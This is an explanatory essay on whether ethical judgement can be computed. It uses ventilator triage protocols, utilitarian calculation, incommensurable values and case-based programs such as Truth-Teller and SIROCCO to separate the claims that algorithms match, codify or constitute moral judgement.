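# Whether ethical judgement can be reduced to computable procedures

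## What it would mean to compute an ethical judgement

An ethical judgement is a decision about what someone ought to do, or whether an act is right, in a particular situation. A computable procedure, or algorithm, is a finite set of exact steps that a machine could follow to reach an answer. Moral philosophers have long debated whether such procedures can replace good judgement. Some have hoped to settle moral disputes by arithmetic or rules. Others, following Aristotle, have held that a good judge relies on practical wisdom (*phronesis*), a trained ability to see what a situation requires that no set of rules can capture. Computers have made the dispute practically important because people can now build these procedures and observe how they perform.

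### One ventilator and two patients

A triage nurse has one free ventilator and two patients who will probably die without it. She reads the charts, looks at both patients and gives one of them the ventilator. A program that replaced her would have to take a description of each patient as input and return one name.

New York State has written something close to such a program, for people to carry out by hand. *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic* (Han and Koch, 2020) describes the 2015 version. A triage officer first checks the patient against a list of conditions that bring death very soon even with aggressive treatment. The officer then takes the patient's SOFA score, which adds up the failure of six organ systems on a scale from 0 to 24, and assigns a colour: red for the highest priority, yellow for intermediate, blue for no ventilator.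 The officer repeats the scoring after 48 hours, after 120 hours, and every 48 hours from then on, and patients who have not improved enough lose the ventilator. A lottery settles ties between adults. The officer never meets the patients and may not compare one with another, so the nurse's choice becomes two separate scorings. If her patients score 5 and 9, the first is red and gets the ventilator, and the second is yellow.

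A state task force made most of the ethical judgements in this protocol before any patient was scored. After 13 focus groups and advice from clinicians and ethicists, it chose to save the most lives, counting a life as saved if the patient survived the present illness. It ruled out old age and ability to pay as criteria, and rejected "first come, first served" because poorer patients may lack transport to the hospital. A computer running the protocol would carry out decisions the task force had already made.

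Even so, the written rules were not quite exact enough to run. Walsh, Pradhan and colleagues (2022), in *How Common SOFA and Ventilator Time Trial Criteria Would Have Performed*, simulated them on the records of 884 Covid-19 patients and had to fill three gaps. For example, a score of exactly 7 at the first assessment fell between the red and yellow bands, so the researchers made it red. All 884 patients had actually received a ventilator, and 360 survived. Only 65 of those survivors would have lived under the protocol. The simulation withdrew ventilators whether or not anyone else was waiting, and it could not count the people who might have been saved by the freed ventilators, so it does not show whether the protocol would have led to more deaths overall. But Han and Koch had themselves advised against applying the 48-hour and 120-hour checks strictly to Covid-19, because those patients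 typically needed ten to fourteen days of ventilation. They needed that information, which came from outside the procedure, to see that the checks were giving bad answers.

### Algorithms and Turing machines

Logicians had a precise notion of "procedure" before electronic computers existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for what logicians call an effective or mechanical method. The method must consist of a finite number of exact instructions. If carried out without error, it must produce the result in a finite number of steps. A human being must be able to carry it out with only paper and pencil, and without insight, intuition or ingenuity. The gap at a score of 7 violated the first condition.

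Following a computable procedure must require no insight, though devising one may. A schoolchild can do long division without the ingenuity it took to invent it. In the 1930s "computer" was still a job title, held by thousands of people who did calculations by rote. A triage officer working from a sheet of scores and a list of cut-offs is doing something very similar.

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the informal idea of an effective method with an exact one. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols, one at a time, on an unlimited tape. A finite table of instructions determines each step from the machine's current state and the symbol it is reading. The American logician Alonzo Church independently reached an equivalent result using quite different mathematics. The Church–Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can carry out every effective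 method. It has no formal proof because "effective method" is an informal notion.

Under the Church–Turing thesis, what is computable does not depend on hardware. If no Turing machine can do a job, a faster chip or a better programming language will not help. The thesis also covers systems that learn. Once training has fixed the numbers inside a neural network, running the network is a very long series of additions and multiplications, which a person could in principle work through on paper. The thesis does not address whether good moral judgement is, or could be replaced by, an effective method.

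### Three claims about computing ethics

Someone who thinks ethics is computable may mean any of three things. The *matching claim* is that some algorithm gives the same verdicts as a good judge over a stated range of cases. The *codification claim* is that correct verdicts follow from a finite set of principles that people could state and apply. The *constitution claim* is that making an ethical judgement consists entirely in carrying out the right procedure.

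A person can accept that a procedure could match a good judge's decisions and still deny that the judgement can be codified as principles people could learn. Suppose a hospital trains a neural network on the decisions of its best triage nurse, and for years afterwards the network and the nurse pick the same patient every time. This would be very strong evidence of matching on that ward. But it may be that nobody can extract a principle from the network's millions of parameters that a trainee could learn, and the nurse may be unable to state one either.

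Codification does not guarantee matching either. People can state and apply the principle "Give the ventilator to the patient who stands to benefit most", and someone might hold that every correct triage verdict follows from it. But applying it requires judging what counts as a benefit, and perhaps no algorithm can do that. *Computational ethics* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2022) observes that even the most detailed allocation policies may leave room for discretion.

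If the New York protocol were flawless, a clerk could apply it to columns of figures without knowing that the figures stood for dying people, and would get every verdict right. Someone could grant this and still deny that the clerk had made an ethical judgement. That person would accept codification but reject constitution. It is also possible to accept constitution but reject codification. A philosopher who regards the mind as a kind of computer might hold that judging consists in the brain's running the right procedure, but that the procedure is too complicated for anyone to write down as principles. That philosopher must still accept matching, because if a good judge's thinking consists in running an algorithm, then at least one algorithm gives the good judge's verdicts.

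Keeping the claims apart helps in assessing a well-known reply to sceptics. In *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009), the American philosopher James Moor assumes for the sake of argument that no algorithm can tell us exactly what to do in every situation. He points out that people still manage to act ethically, and asks why a robot could not be given a procedure equivalent to whatever one they use. This gives some support to the modest claim that a machine could match human judgements, because a robot, like a person, can be competent without being perfect. But the reply depends on people using a procedure. If the wise nurse does not follow a series of exact steps, there is no equivalent procedure to give a robot, and it would have to reach her verdicts in some other way.

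### Why a table of answers is not enough

The matching claim is trivially true for any finite list of cases. If the wisest available judge writes a verdict beside each case, a program that finds a case in the list and prints its verdict meets all four conditions for an effective method. This holds whether the judge used principles, used intuition or tossed a coin.

The SOFA scale has 25 possible values, so a table of 625 lines could give a judgement for every pair of scores two patients might have. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about each patient would expand the table to about 655 million lines. No committee could fill it in, but because the table is finite, the algorithm exists in the mathematical sense, even if nobody ever learns what the entries should be. Someone who believes that good judgement can't be reduced to rules can consistently accept this.

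The difficulty is with cases that the table omits or describes badly. If no column records whether a patient has refused ventilation, the program will treat patients who have refused it the same as those who have not. Choosing the columns is therefore itself an ethical decision. New York's guidelines deliberately leave out race and social status, and they do not count an order against resuscitation as a reason to withhold a ventilator, since such an order concerns a different treatment. The matching claim becomes interesting when it is the claim that a procedure far shorter than a list of all possible cases can give the verdicts a good judge would give on cases nobody has judged in advance.

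Somebody also has to supply the answers, or the principles that generate them. Philosophy Now's *The Morality Machine* imagines a device that answers every moral question, and notes that it could work only if we were able to recognise that a given set of principles answers those questions correctly. Anyone able to certify that would already have some grasp of the right answers, independent of the machine.

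### From Leibniz to machine ethics

People hoped to mechanise such answers long before the computer. Around 1300 the Catalan philosopher Ramon Llull designed small devices of stacked discs for answering questions in limited fields, and he envisaged a general method that would extend to the nature of goodness. The German philosopher and mathematician Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who showed a calculating machine in London and Paris in 1673, took the idea further. In 1685 he described a method by which people in a dispute could say "Let us calculate" and find out who was right. Numbers would stand for truths, so that reasoning became a kind of arithmetic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leibniz hoped this would work for ethics as well as mathematics.

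Leibniz made little progress on the symbolic language he needed to calculate moral answers. Two years before his death he was still writing that he would hope to create it if he were younger or had talented helpers. His difficulty was finding the right symbols for moral ideas. Calculation could not begin without them, and a better calculating machine would not have supplied them. A century later, Jeremy Bentham's arithmetic of pleasure and pain was a narrower attempt to make moral questions calculable.

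Machine ethics is a recent research field that tries to build systems able to apply or learn ethical standards. An early contribution, Moor's *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), argued that how well computers can decide is mostly an empirical matter, to be settled separately for each kind of decision. Researchers held the field's first symposium in 2005. Anderson and Anderson's *Machine Ethics* (2011) describes the field's aim as giving machines ethical principles, or a procedure for working through the dilemmas they meet, and contrasts this with ethics for the people who use machines. *On Computable Morality* (2011), a chapter in the same volume, separates whether machines can give moral advice from whether they should. To take an example of Moor's, a robot might choose a person's next meal very competently, but the person could still reasonably prefer to choose it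 herself.

### Moor's four kinds of ethical agent

*The Nature, Importance, and Difficulty of Machine Ethics* (Moor, 2006) provides the field's most widely used classification, and Moor's later essays supply the examples. An *ethical-impact agent* is any machine whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not. Robot camel jockeys in Qatar are an example because they reduced the exploitation of children as riders. An *implicit ethical agent* is a machine whose designers have built ethical considerations into it, usually for safety or security. Examples include a cash machine that pays out the right amount and a device that warns pilots when they are near the ground.

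An *explicit ethical agent* can identify what is ethically relevant in a variety of situations, work out what to do, and resolve conflicts between principles reasonably. Moor regarded such machines as futuristic and illustrated them with the robots in Isaac Asimov's stories, which consult three laws before they act. A *full ethical agent* can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things). The standard example is a normal adult human.

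Software that ran the New York protocol would be an implicit agent, as an autopilot arguably is, because the task force had done the ethical thinking beforehand. Moor (2007), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics*, allows that the difference between implicit and explicit agents may sometimes be one of degree, and he counts a machine as explicit if it has general principles "or at least act[s] as if it had" them. A machine that only acts as if it had principles is evidence for matching but not for codification, which requires principles that somebody can state. Full agency raises the constitution claim, because its definition includes consciousness and free will.

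### What a correct answer is measured against

Awad and colleagues distinguish descriptive ethics, the study of people's actual moral beliefs and behaviour, from normative ethics, the study of what is right and wrong. Suppose an algorithm learns from a hospital's past ventilator decisions and reproduces them perfectly. It would describe the staff's decisions accurately, but if the staff had favoured patients who resembled themselves, it would favour the same patients. Awad and colleagues expect this kind of analysis to reveal factors that the official policy never mentions, some of which might be sound criteria and others bias, and they leave it to ethicists and clinicians, with input from the public, to decide which are which.

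Moor contrasts decisions that have clear standards of success, which are easy to check, with those that have fuzzy ones. Someone who bets on horses either picks winners or does not, and if she does, nobody needs to hear her reasons. A professor's grades have no such test, so the professor has to justify them. Moor's example of a computer working under fuzzy standards was MYCIN, a 1970s program that used over 200 if-then rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections and could print the reasoning behind its advice. In a preliminary trial, experts found its recommendations acceptable in 75% of cases, but they disagreed with each other about some cases, so it is hard to say what a perfect score would have been. Moor thinks that justifications are the best test of ethical decisions too. However, judging a justification also takes moral judgement, so the examiner faces the same problem.

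The matching claim is normative because it refers to a *good* judge. An output is correct if it agrees with what such a judge would decide, and a survey of what nurses or the public decide is at best evidence of that. Picking the judge is already an ethical choice. New York's task force set out to save the most lives, whereas some of the other pandemic guidelines that Han and Koch review also gave weight to the years of life a patient had left. If a man of seventy has a SOFA score of 6 and a woman of thirty has a score of 8, the New York protocol codes him red and her yellow, a lower priority, so he gets the ventilator. A program that gave enough weight to remaining years would give it to her, and both programs would have calculated correctly.

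## Adding up harms and benefits

A program that weighs years of life against chances of survival assigns a number to each benefit and harm, adds the numbers for every available act, and recommends the act with the largest total. This method is the oldest worked-out proposal for computing ethics. Leibniz had no symbols to calculate with, and in the following century two philosophers tried to calculate with quantities of happiness.

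### Hutcheson's formulas and Bentham's sums

Francis Hutcheson, in *An Inquiry into the Original of Our Ideas of Beauty and Virtue* (1725), treated the good a person produces as their benevolence multiplied by their ability, or M = B × A, where M is the "moment of good". Dividing by ability gives B = M/A, a measure of the person's virtue. If a rich merchant with an ability of 100 produces 50 units of good, his virtue is 0.5. A poor neighbour with an ability of 4 who produces 4 units scores 1, the maximum. Hutcheson also corrected for self-interest. If the merchant acted partly because he stood to gain 20 units himself, his score drops to (50 − 20)/100, or 0.3. If he had instead lost 20 units by doing the good deed, they would be added. Hutcheson admitted that applying mathematics to morals might at first seem "extravagant and wild", but he very much liked the result that poverty excludes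 nobody from the most heroic virtue.

Hutcheson used these formulas to grade the person who acts. To choose between acts, he multiplied the amount of happiness by the number of people who would enjoy it, and did the same for misery. Where effects were uncertain, he wanted the probabilities of both happiness and misery computed. He also let the "dignity, or moral importance" of the people affected make up for their small number, but he gave no scale for measuring it.

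Jeremy Bentham's *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789) has a fuller procedure. Bentham listed seven dimensions of a pleasure or pain: its intensity, its duration, how certain it is, how soon it will come, its fecundity (the chance that more of the same kind will follow), its purity (the chance that the opposite kind will not follow) and its extent (the number of people affected). The calculation starts with one person, adding up the values of all the pleasures the act seems likely to cause them, immediately and later, and subtracting the pains. It then repeats this for everyone else affected and combines the results into a balance for the whole community.

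Bentham thought people already valued property this way. An estate is worth more if the owner will hold it for longer, is surer of getting it, or will get it sooner. But he noted that nobody counts the intensity of the pleasures it will bring, because that depends on how the owner uses it. A moral calculation must include intensity, but Bentham gave no unit for it. His procedure therefore fails the first condition for an effective method, that every instruction be exact.

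### Expected value and a weight that changes the answer

The modern form of the sum is expected value. For each act, list the possible outcomes, multiply the probability of each outcome by its value, and add the results:

EV(act) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

The probability *p* corresponds to Bentham's dimension of certainty, and the value *v* includes most of his other dimensions. Hooker, in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, distinguishes consequentialists who judge an act by its expected value from those who judge it by its actual consequences. A program choosing in advance can only use expected value.

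In the earlier example of the man of seventy and the woman of thirty, suppose the man has a 70% chance of surviving with the ventilator, the woman has a 55% chance, and neither can survive without it. If they survive, he can expect to live 12 more years and she can expect to live 50. Suppose also that surviving the present illness is worth 1 and each further year adds *w*. The expected value of treating him is then 0.70 × (1 + 12*w*), and the expected value of treating her is 0.55 × (1 + 50*w*).

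| Weight on each further year | Treat the man | Treat the woman | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.700 | 0.550 | the man |
| 0.005 | 0.742 | 0.688 | the man |
| 0.01 | 0.784 | 0.825 | the woman |

The recommendation switches when *w* is just under 0.008. The program cannot determine from either patient's chart whether *w* should be above or below that value. New York's task force in effect set the weight at zero when it decided to count only survival of the present illness, and zero is as much a moral choice as 0.01. Hutcheson faced the same problem when he said that the good a gift does depends on both its size and the recipient's poverty. His claim is plausible, but someone still has to decide how much poverty should count.

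We could estimate the weight from a good judge's verdicts. If she would treat the woman here, her weight must be above 0.008. If, in another case, she prefers a patient with an 80% chance and 20 years to live over one with a 60% chance and 40 years, her weight must be below 0.025. Enough verdicts may narrow the range so that the formula could predict her verdicts on new patients. That would support the matching claim, and also the codification claim, since people can state and apply a formula with a known weight. But the judge had to reach her verdicts before anyone could fit the formula to them. Perhaps no single weight fits them all, in which case she is responding to something the formula omits.

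### Using the sum as a standard without calculating it

Bentham wanted people to keep his procedure in view and come as close to it as they could, though he did not expect them to carry it out strictly before every moral judgment. Later critics argued that act utilitarianism, the view that an act is right if and only if it does at least as much good as any alternative, defeats itself when people try to apply it. If a bystander stops to compare the benefits of rescuing a drowning man with those of leaving him, the man drowns. Applying the view also leads to an infinite regress. Someone choosing between acts A and B might calculate, but calculating is itself an act, C, with its own drawbacks. Working out whether to do A, B or C is a fourth act, D, and so on.

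The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart answered that a utilitarian who is short of time can follow rules of thumb, such as keeping promises. The critics replied that the utilitarian must still decide in each case whether to follow the rule or calculate, which starts the regress again.

Bales (1971), in *Act-utilitarianism*, argued that these objections confuse a standard of rightness, which is an account of what makes acts right, with a decision procedure, which is a method people can use to find out which act to choose. The objections may show that calculating consequences is a bad decision procedure, but the utilitarian standard could still be true. Bales gives the extreme example of saying that right acts are the ones that have the property of rightness, which is certainly true but no help at all to anyone making a decision.

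Bales applies the distinction to a case from the American philosopher Richard Brandt. During the war, the British government asks everyone to save fuel by heating their rooms to no more than 50°F. A Frenchman living in England reasons that most of the English will obey, that a little extra gas will not affect the war, and that one more warm person is a gain. If everyone reasoned like this, Britain would lose the war. Bales points out that everyone's turning up the heating would therefore be wrong by the utilitarian standard. The Frenchman's method, which is to estimate the consequences of his own act, leads to disaster when everyone adopts it. The danger is greater with a program that runs in every house, because every copy will make the same calculation.

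A utilitarian can therefore accept the sum of harms and benefits as the standard and still advise people not to compute it. Eggleston (2014), in *Act utilitarianism*, calls such views indirect utilitarianism, and Hooker argues that consequentialists should recommend a decision procedure dominated by rules. Hutcheson had already recognized part of the reason when he observed that many laws forbid a whole class of actions, including some useful ones, because people allowed to make exceptions would make too many mistakes.

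For a utilitarian, the best algorithm may not add up harms and benefits at all. The triage officer in New York looks up a colour, and the protocol is good if following it does more good than following the alternatives. Checking this requires evidence about what happens to patients, which the protocol alone does not provide. The distinction between how a person makes a judgement and what makes it correct also counts against one version of the constitution claim. If a person can judge well without adding up consequences, then making an ethical judgement does not consist in adding them up, even if the sum is what makes the judgement correct.

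Computers remove some of the practical objections. A machine might add up the harms and benefits in time to save a drowning man, although some calculations take too long on any machine. It avoids an endless regress of calculating how long to calculate only because a programmer has set a time limit, which the program did not work out for itself.

### The small-improvement argument

All of this assumes that the values of different outcomes can be put on one scale. The philosopher Joseph Raz challenged the assumption with the example of someone who could succeed either in the law or as a clarinettist. Neither life looks like the better one. Nor do the two seem exactly equal, because then any small improvement to the legal career would tip the balance, and it does not seem to. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, uses a lawyer and a philosopher, and makes the improvement a $1,000 rise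 in the lawyer's salary. She sets out the argument like this:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore A is not better than B, worse than B or equal to B.

The conclusion follows because anything better than A would also be better than anything equal to A. If the premises are true of even one pair of options, no single score can represent their values. The first premise would require A and B to have equal scores. The second would require A+ to have a higher score than A, and therefore a higher score than B, which contradicts the third. Moral choices can have the same structure. A city may have money for either a hospice or a children's library, and adding an armchair to the hospice may not settle which to fund.

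Some philosophers reply that either one career is better or the two are equal, and we cannot tell which. Chang answers with a choice between a cup of coffee and a cup of tea. You may judge that neither tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant tea would still not taste better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. The argument works well for drinks but is weaker for hospices and libraries, where nobody has the authority over the answer that you have over your own taste.

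Another of Chang's arguments does not depend on any particular judgement. Raising the lawyer's salary a little at a time would eventually make the legal career clearly better than the other, and lowering the salary would eventually make that career clearly worse. Chang finds it plausible that a single dollar can never turn a worse career into a better one. If so, there must be a salary in between at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The careers cannot be equal at that salary either, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it worse, so a single dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

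This resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald. Philosophers such as John Broome think "better than" is vague in the way "bald" is, so in hard cases it is neither true nor false that one option is better. Chang denies that her argument depends on vagueness and holds that the options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* reports that many counterexamples have weakened Broome's main argument against incommensurability, but the vagueness view still has defenders, partly because everyone already accepts that some words are vague.

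### Programs that can answer "neither"

Even if Chang is right, a computer can handle such cases. A program can score each option separately on each value, and call one option better only if it scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. Mathematicians call the result a partial ordering, because it can leave some pairs unranked. Suppose A scores 5 for comfort and 3 for learning, and B scores 3 and 5. The program returns "neither is better". If A's comfort score rises to 6, the new A is better than the old one but still not better than B, as the argument requires.

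However, this rule returns "neither" far too often. A superb hospice would fail to beat a dismal library if the library scored one point higher for learning. The program also still needs a way to choose. It could pick at random among the options that nothing else beats, but then it might exchange A+ for B and later B for A, ending up with something worse than it started with. To prevent this, it would have to keep track of its earlier choices.

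A better rule allows a range of weights. Suppose the task force can agree only that a further year of life is worth between 0.005 and 0.01. As the table shows, the man scores higher at one end of the range and the woman at the other, so the program reports that neither has the stronger claim. Raising the man's chance of survival from 70% to 71% does not change this, but raising it to 74% puts him ahead across the whole range. The rule gives sensible answers in lopsided cases and leaves close ones open, but someone must now justify two numbers, the top and bottom of the range, instead of one.

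Neither method explains what a verdict of "neither" means. The nurse should look for more information if the reason is ignorance, but more information will not help if the options are on a par. On Wlodek Rabinowicz's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two things are on a par when it is rationally permissible to prefer either one. On that reading, the range contains all the weights a reasonable person might use. Boot (2017) notes that Raz also thought that incommensurability is pervasive but does not prevent a rationally justified choice. If so, two good judges may choose differently without either being mistaken, and a program should count as matching them if it chooses any option that a good judge could.

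### Whether fairness is a matter of numbers

Some critics object to weighing people's claims numerically at all. They say that treating people fairly means attending to each person's circumstances and needs, and that equalizing measured features can't achieve this, however carefully the features are weighted. *Machine Ethics: Do Androids Dream of Being Good People?* (2023) argues that computing outcomes misses the point if ethics is more than following a code of conduct, and concludes that "value rationality is beyond numbers".

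The objection is persuasive against a program that reduces each patient to one total, because two patients with the same total may differ in ways that matter and that a good nurse might notice. It is less persuasive against computation in general, because a program can store detailed facts about a person without adding them together. Using scores can also protect patients from favouritism. New York had its triage officers work from scores, away from the patients. An officer who could respond to everything about a patient could also respond to the patient's accent or charm. To distinguish attention to someone's circumstances from favouritism, the critics need to say which differences between people should count.

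## Looking up past cases

One way to find out which differences between people should count is to look at how good judges settled earlier cases. A judge who works like this finds the settled case most like the new one and gives the same verdict. She needs no formula for adding up harms and benefits. If that is all she does, ethical judgement is a kind of information retrieval, which computers do very well.

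### Casuistry and legal precedent

Moral philosophers call reasoning from case to case *casuistry*. Catholic theologians practised it most intensively between about 1550 and 1650, and the French mathematician Blaise Pascal damaged its reputation by mocking how ingeniously the Jesuits used it to excuse sins. Albert Jonsen and Stephen Toulmin defended it in *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988). Both had worked in the 1970s with a US national commission on the ethics of research on human subjects. Its members usually agreed about particular kinds of research but disagreed about their reasons. Jonsen and Toulmin concluded that people can be surer of the verdict on a case than of any principle behind it.

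A casuist starts from a paradigm, a case so clear that hardly anyone disputes the verdict, and works outwards to cases that resemble it less and less. The medieval Church condemned lending at interest, and the paradigm was a lender who profits from a neighbour's need. A merchant who borrows to pay for a trading voyage, however, expects to make money, and the lender gives up profits he could have earned himself. Casuists came to accept that this lender could charge for the lost profits, but they still condemned profiting from a neighbour's need.

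The ethicist Carson Strong turned the method into a series of steps, which McLaren and Ashley summarize in *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* (1995). The reasoner lists the relevant principles and duties, the possible actions, and the morally relevant ways cases of this type can differ. For each action, she then finds a paradigm case in which that action would be justified. Finally, she decides which paradigm is closest to the present case. These steps would form an algorithm if "closest" had an exact meaning.

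Common-law judges also reason from past cases. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer could be liable to a woman who said she had found a decomposed snail in her ginger beer. Three years later the Privy Council, then the final court of appeal for Australia, ruled on the case of a man who had got dermatitis from chemicals in his woollen underwear. The manufacturer's lawyers argued that underwear, unlike ginger beer, is not swallowed. The judges thought this made no difference and followed the snail case, because both products had reached the customer with a hidden defect. A search for similar words would probably not have matched the two cases.

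Legal precedents have an authority that moral ones lack. A lower court must follow a higher court's ruling even if its judges think the ruling was wrong. If an earlier moral verdict was wrong, a good moral judge should drop it, but a program that only retrieves verdicts will repeat the mistake.

### Truth-Teller

Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that argued both sides of a legal dispute by citing past cases. Then, in the 1990s, he and Bruce McLaren wrote Truth-Teller at the University of Pittsburgh. It compared pairs of dilemmas about whether to tell the truth. In one pair, Victor, a young lawyer, must decide whether to tell a client that he has never handled the kind of complex transaction the client needs. Terry, who coaches a children's baseball team, discovers halfway through the season that his star player is three months over the age limit, and must decide whether to ignore it.

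Truth-Teller used a formal description of each story because it could not process the text itself. The description listed the people affected, their relationships (from a set of about 80), the possible actions and the reasons for each action. Every reason came under one of four headings: fairness, veracity, producing benefit or avoiding harm.

The program first paired up the reasons in the two cases. It matched the client's right to know about Victor's inexperience with the opposing teams' right to expect that Terry will keep to the rules, because both come under fairness. Terry's wish to set the children an example of honesty had no counterpart in Victor's case.

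Next, the program tagged each reason with how critical the consequences were, whether the reason was altruistic, whether an ethical principle supported it, and how much trust and duty the relationship involved. A lawyer owes more to a client than a coach owes to the other team, so the fairness reason counted as stronger for Victor. The program then selected the similarities and differences worth mentioning and turned them into English.

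The resulting text gave reasons why each man had the stronger basis for telling the truth. Victor's reason was that his client trusts him. Terry's were that children may follow his example, his team probably gains little from keeping quiet, and his motives for speaking up are unselfish, whereas Victor might do it partly to win future business. When the program compared Victor with Josh, whom a murderer asks for his next victim's address, it classed the two dilemmas as too different to compare because only Josh's involved a threat to life.

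Truth-Teller counted one reason as stronger than another if its consequences were more critical, or if it ranked higher on at least one of the other tags and lower on none. The second test works like the partial ordering that leaves some hospices and libraries unranked. Under the rule as McLaren and Ashley state it, two reasons can each be stronger than the other if one has more critical consequences and the other involves more trust.

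To evaluate the program, McLaren and Ashley asked five ethicists to grade 22 comparisons from 1 to 10, as they would grade short answers by undergraduates. Truth-Teller had produced 20 of the comparisons from randomly selected pairs of cases. A graduate student in medical ethics and a law professor had written the other two. The graders knew that some comparisons came from people and some from a program, but not which.

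| Average grade | Reasonableness | Completeness | Sensitivity to context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth-Teller (20 texts) | 6.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| People (2 texts) | 8.2 | 7.7 | 7.8 |

Two of the program's texts scored higher than the weaker human one on all three measures. In a second test, the ethicists graded a set of five comparisons between Victor's case and other cases, and the averages rose to between 6.7 and 7.0. These are respectable results for 1995, but two human texts are too few for a firm comparison, and the people and the program had not compared the same pairs of cases. Strong, whose procedure had helped to inspire the work, was also one of the graders. Several graders complained that the program's texts included no hypotheticals. A person might have considered whether Victor could bring in a more experienced colleague. The grades also provide little evidence about the matching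 claim, because Truth-Teller's output did not include a judgement on whether Victor should tell his client.

### SIROCCO

McLaren's next program, SIROCCO, had to find the relevant cases itself. Its material came from engineering. The US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) created a Board of Ethical Review in 1954 to give opinions on how the society's code of ethics applies to particular circumstances. Seven licensed engineers sit on the board, which has issued more than 650 opinions.

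A code of ethics can require engineers both to protect the public and to keep their clients' secrets. Suppose a client reveals in confidence that the wiring in a block of flats is dangerous. Neither principle settles what the engineer should do. McLaren (2003), in *Extensionally Defining Principles and Cases in Ethics*, argued that it is difficult, if not impossible, to define such principles so that people can apply them by deduction. But when experts explain a decision, they often link a principle to the specific facts. Together, these links form an *extensional* definition, which gives a term's meaning through its instances. Engineers can then learn what "protecting the public" requires from the cases in which experts have applied it.

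SIROCCO used these links. Someone first rewrote the new case in a restricted language as an ordered list of events. The program found past cases with similar events, then checked whether the events in the best candidates came in a similar order and involved people in similar roles. It then suggested principles and precedents that might be relevant to the new case, choosing from those the board had connected with those facts.

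McLaren tested the idea by comparing SIROCCO with a version that lacked the information linking principles to facts. The full program predicted the relevant principles and cases better, and it also outperformed a program that searched the full text of the opinions. The result suggests that the board's explanations contain useful information about what its principles mean, beyond the wording of the principles. It does not show that a program can decide cases by retrieval. *Precedent-Based Professional Role Ethics for AI Decision Analysis* (Rauch, 2025) notes that McLaren designed SIROCCO to assist people and that it did not reach ethical judgements on its own. If it returned one precedent that favoured speaking out and another that favoured silence, the engineer had to work out which was closer to the current case.

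### How the weights decide the nearest case

Suppose a program takes that last step too. A doctor wants to know whether she may reveal something a patient told her in confidence. The program describes each case by three features, each marked 1 for yes or 0 for no. Its archive contains two precedents, P and Q. An ethics committee permitted disclosure in P and forbade it in Q.

| Feature | New case | P (permitted) | Q (forbidden) |
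|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's life is in danger | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| The doctor first urged the patient to reveal it himself | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The doctor would tell only the person in danger | 0 | 1 | 0 |

To measure the distance between two cases, the program adds up the weights of the features on which they differ. If every feature has a weight of 1, the new case is at a distance of 2 from P and 1 from Q. Q is nearer, so the program forbids disclosure. If the danger to life has a weight of 3 instead, the distance to Q rises to 3 while the distance to P stays at 2, so the program follows P and permits disclosure.

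Both calculations use the same facts and precedents. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and *w*₃, the program permits disclosure whenever *w*₁ is greater than *w*₂ + *w*₃. Whoever sets the weights therefore settles the moral question of whether a threat to someone's life justifies disclosure when the doctor has taken neither precaution, and does so before the program looks up any precedents.

Equal weights are no more neutral than unequal ones. Suppose the programmer replaces the question about danger with three questions, on whether the danger is grave, likely and close at hand. If all three answers are yes in the new case and in P, and no in Q, the new case differs from Q on three features and from P on two. The program now permits disclosure, even though every feature has a weight of 1.

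A larger archive makes the weights less important, because more new cases will match a settled one exactly. But just ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different cases, which is more than the NSPE's board has decided in seven decades.

### Whether a program can learn what counts as similar

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1972) that calling two things similar tells us very little until we know which respects matter, since any two things are alike in some respects and different in others. At an airport, a pilot groups luggage by weight, while a passenger groups it by owner and destination, and nothing about the suitcases themselves makes either grouping the correct one.

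Karl Popper, in *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), raised a similar difficulty about an "induction machine", a device that would discover laws by noticing repetitions. He accepted that people could build one, but argued that its makers would first have to decide what its world consisted of and what counted as similar within it, and so would solve part of the problem themselves.

One reply is that a machine can learn the weights from a good judge's verdicts, as it could learn the value of a further year of life. If she permits disclosure in the doctor's case, *w*₁ must be greater than *w*₂ + *w*₃. Given enough verdicts, a program can search for weights that place settled cases with the same verdict close together. The programmer does not have to choose the weights, and can test them on cases the judge has decided that were not used in the search.

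This answers the charge that the programmer's own opinions about the weights decide every case. It is a weaker answer to Popper, because someone still has to choose the features, unless the program learns those too, and someone has to choose the judge. Using one set of weights also assumes that a feature counts the same way in every case, which some philosophers deny.

### Language models that look up precedents and rules

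Truth-Teller and SIROCCO both needed cases in a special notation. Language models, which are trained on large amounts of text, can translate ordinary prose into such notation automatically. ProEthica, a system that Christopher Rauch is developing at Drexel University, uses a language model to search the engineering board's opinions. *Component-Aware Case Retrieval for Professional Ethics with Ontology-Constrained LLM Extraction* (Rauch and Weber, 2027) describes how the model breaks each opinion into nine components, including roles, principles and actions. A user can then see whether two cases are similar because of the people's roles or because of what they did.

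Over 119 cases, the system was three to eight times as likely as random selection to find a precedent that the board had cited. For example, if each search returned ten of the other 118 cases, random selection would include a particular cited precedent about 8% of the time, and the system would include it roughly 25% to 68% of the time. This would be useful to someone searching a large archive, but an engineer who relied on it alone could miss an important ruling.

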